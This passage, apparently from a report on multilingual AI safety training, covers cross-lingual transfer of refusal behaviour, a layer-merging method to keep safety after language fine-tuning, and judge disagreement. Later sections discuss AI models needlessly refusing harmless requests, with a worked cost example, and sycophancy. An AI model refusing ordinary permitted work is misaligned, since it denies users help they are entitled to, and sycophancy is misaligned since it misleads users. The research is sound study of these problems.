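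Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. Llama 3 8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0% when the student wrote the answers. In Swahili, which was not a training language, the failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Removing either the English version of the request or the instruction to reason in English raised the average failure rate. This suggests that the model could already apply its English safety behaviour to other languages once it had the request in English, but did not do so reliably on its own.

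After training on the teacher's answers, Qwen3 8B still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, down from 94.9%. Only 6.7 percentage points of that were unsafe answers. The other 57.1 were unnatural or irrelevant text, which better safety training can't fix because the model can't write Swahili.

The method needs no written answers, which Qin and colleagues say cost $650 to generate for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference training. It needs accurate translations of the requests and a model that is already safe in one language. When the student wrote the answers, Llama's scores on general knowledge and mathematics did not fall noticeably. But when the researchers gave the teacher ready-made refusals instead, Llama's knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, so a model can give few harmful answers and still have lost much of its general ability.

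The judge's instructions did not mention the language of the answer, so a fluent English refusal of a Thai request could count as a success. The safety scores don't show how often this happened.

### Swapping layers between models

A developer may want to improve a model's Korean without losing its safety. In Shin and Hwang's experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions in each target language made safety worse, raising Llama's average unsafe rate from 46.0% to 53.9%. Their remedy merges two fine-tuned versions of the same model:

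1. Fine-tune one copy on English safety examples and another on instructions in the target language.
2. For each part of each layer, measure how much each copy changed from the original model, as a share of that copy's total change.
3. Use the part from the safety copy if its share is larger by more than 0.001, and the part from the language copy if the reverse is true.
4. Otherwise, average the two parts.

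If one part accounts for 2.0% of the safety copy's change and 1.5% of the language copy's, the difference is 0.5 percentage points, and the merged model uses the safety copy's version of that part. Merging takes no further training once the developer has fine-tuned both copies.

Swapping whole layers gave an average unsafe rate of 31.4% for Llama and 38.1% for Qwen3, compared with 38.7% and 42.7% when one model was fine-tuned on both kinds of data. Swapping was safer than mixing the data, but it still left Llama less safe than English safety training alone. The model with only English safety training had no extra training in the target language, though, so it doesn't meet the same need.

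All these rates come from one automatic judge, and a second judge often gave very different rates. The first labeled 55.9% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, while the second labeled 14.7%. Swapping made the language-trained models safer on average according to both judges, but the true rates are uncertain.

The merged models scored about as well as the language-trained ones on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. Those tests accept only exact answers, so they don't show whether the merged models still write good Korean or reply in the user's language.

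### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on any test containing only harmful requests. Training a model to refuse too often is a real risk here, especially in the 12-language study, where every preferred answer was a refusal. The main evaluations of the three remedies measure harmful answers and general ability, but not how often a model refuses harmless requests that look risky, such as a question about how to store medicines safely.

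Needless refusals can greatly outnumber the harmful answers that training prevents. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and training lowers harmful answers from 20% to 2% of harmful requests but raises needless refusals from 1% to 3% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the training prevents 180 harmful answers and adds 19,980 needless refusals. A developer might still accept this to prevent very serious harm.

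### Honesty, sycophancy and other trained behaviour

There is some evidence that other trained behaviour can transfer between languages. Oppong and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning only in English enabled models to do tasks in other languages. The 2023 study of sentiment analysis found that unwanted behaviour, in this case bias, can transfer too. Another side effect is the drift into English after English-only refusal training, which appears in languages the training did not include.

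None of this shows whether training a model in English to be honest, or to avoid sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), also works in Swahili. Refusal is a poor guide because a model can refuse by recognising a dangerous topic and giving a stock reply. An honest answer depends on what the model knows, and models often fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. Sycophancy may also depend on local customs about politeness, which a translated test would miss.

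The same uncertainty applies to narrow fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. Shin and Hwang found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions in a language could make a model less safe in that language, but this doesn't show whether the damage spreads to other languages. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model in one language and measuring its behaviour before and after in several others that it reads well, while also testing how well it understands the same items.
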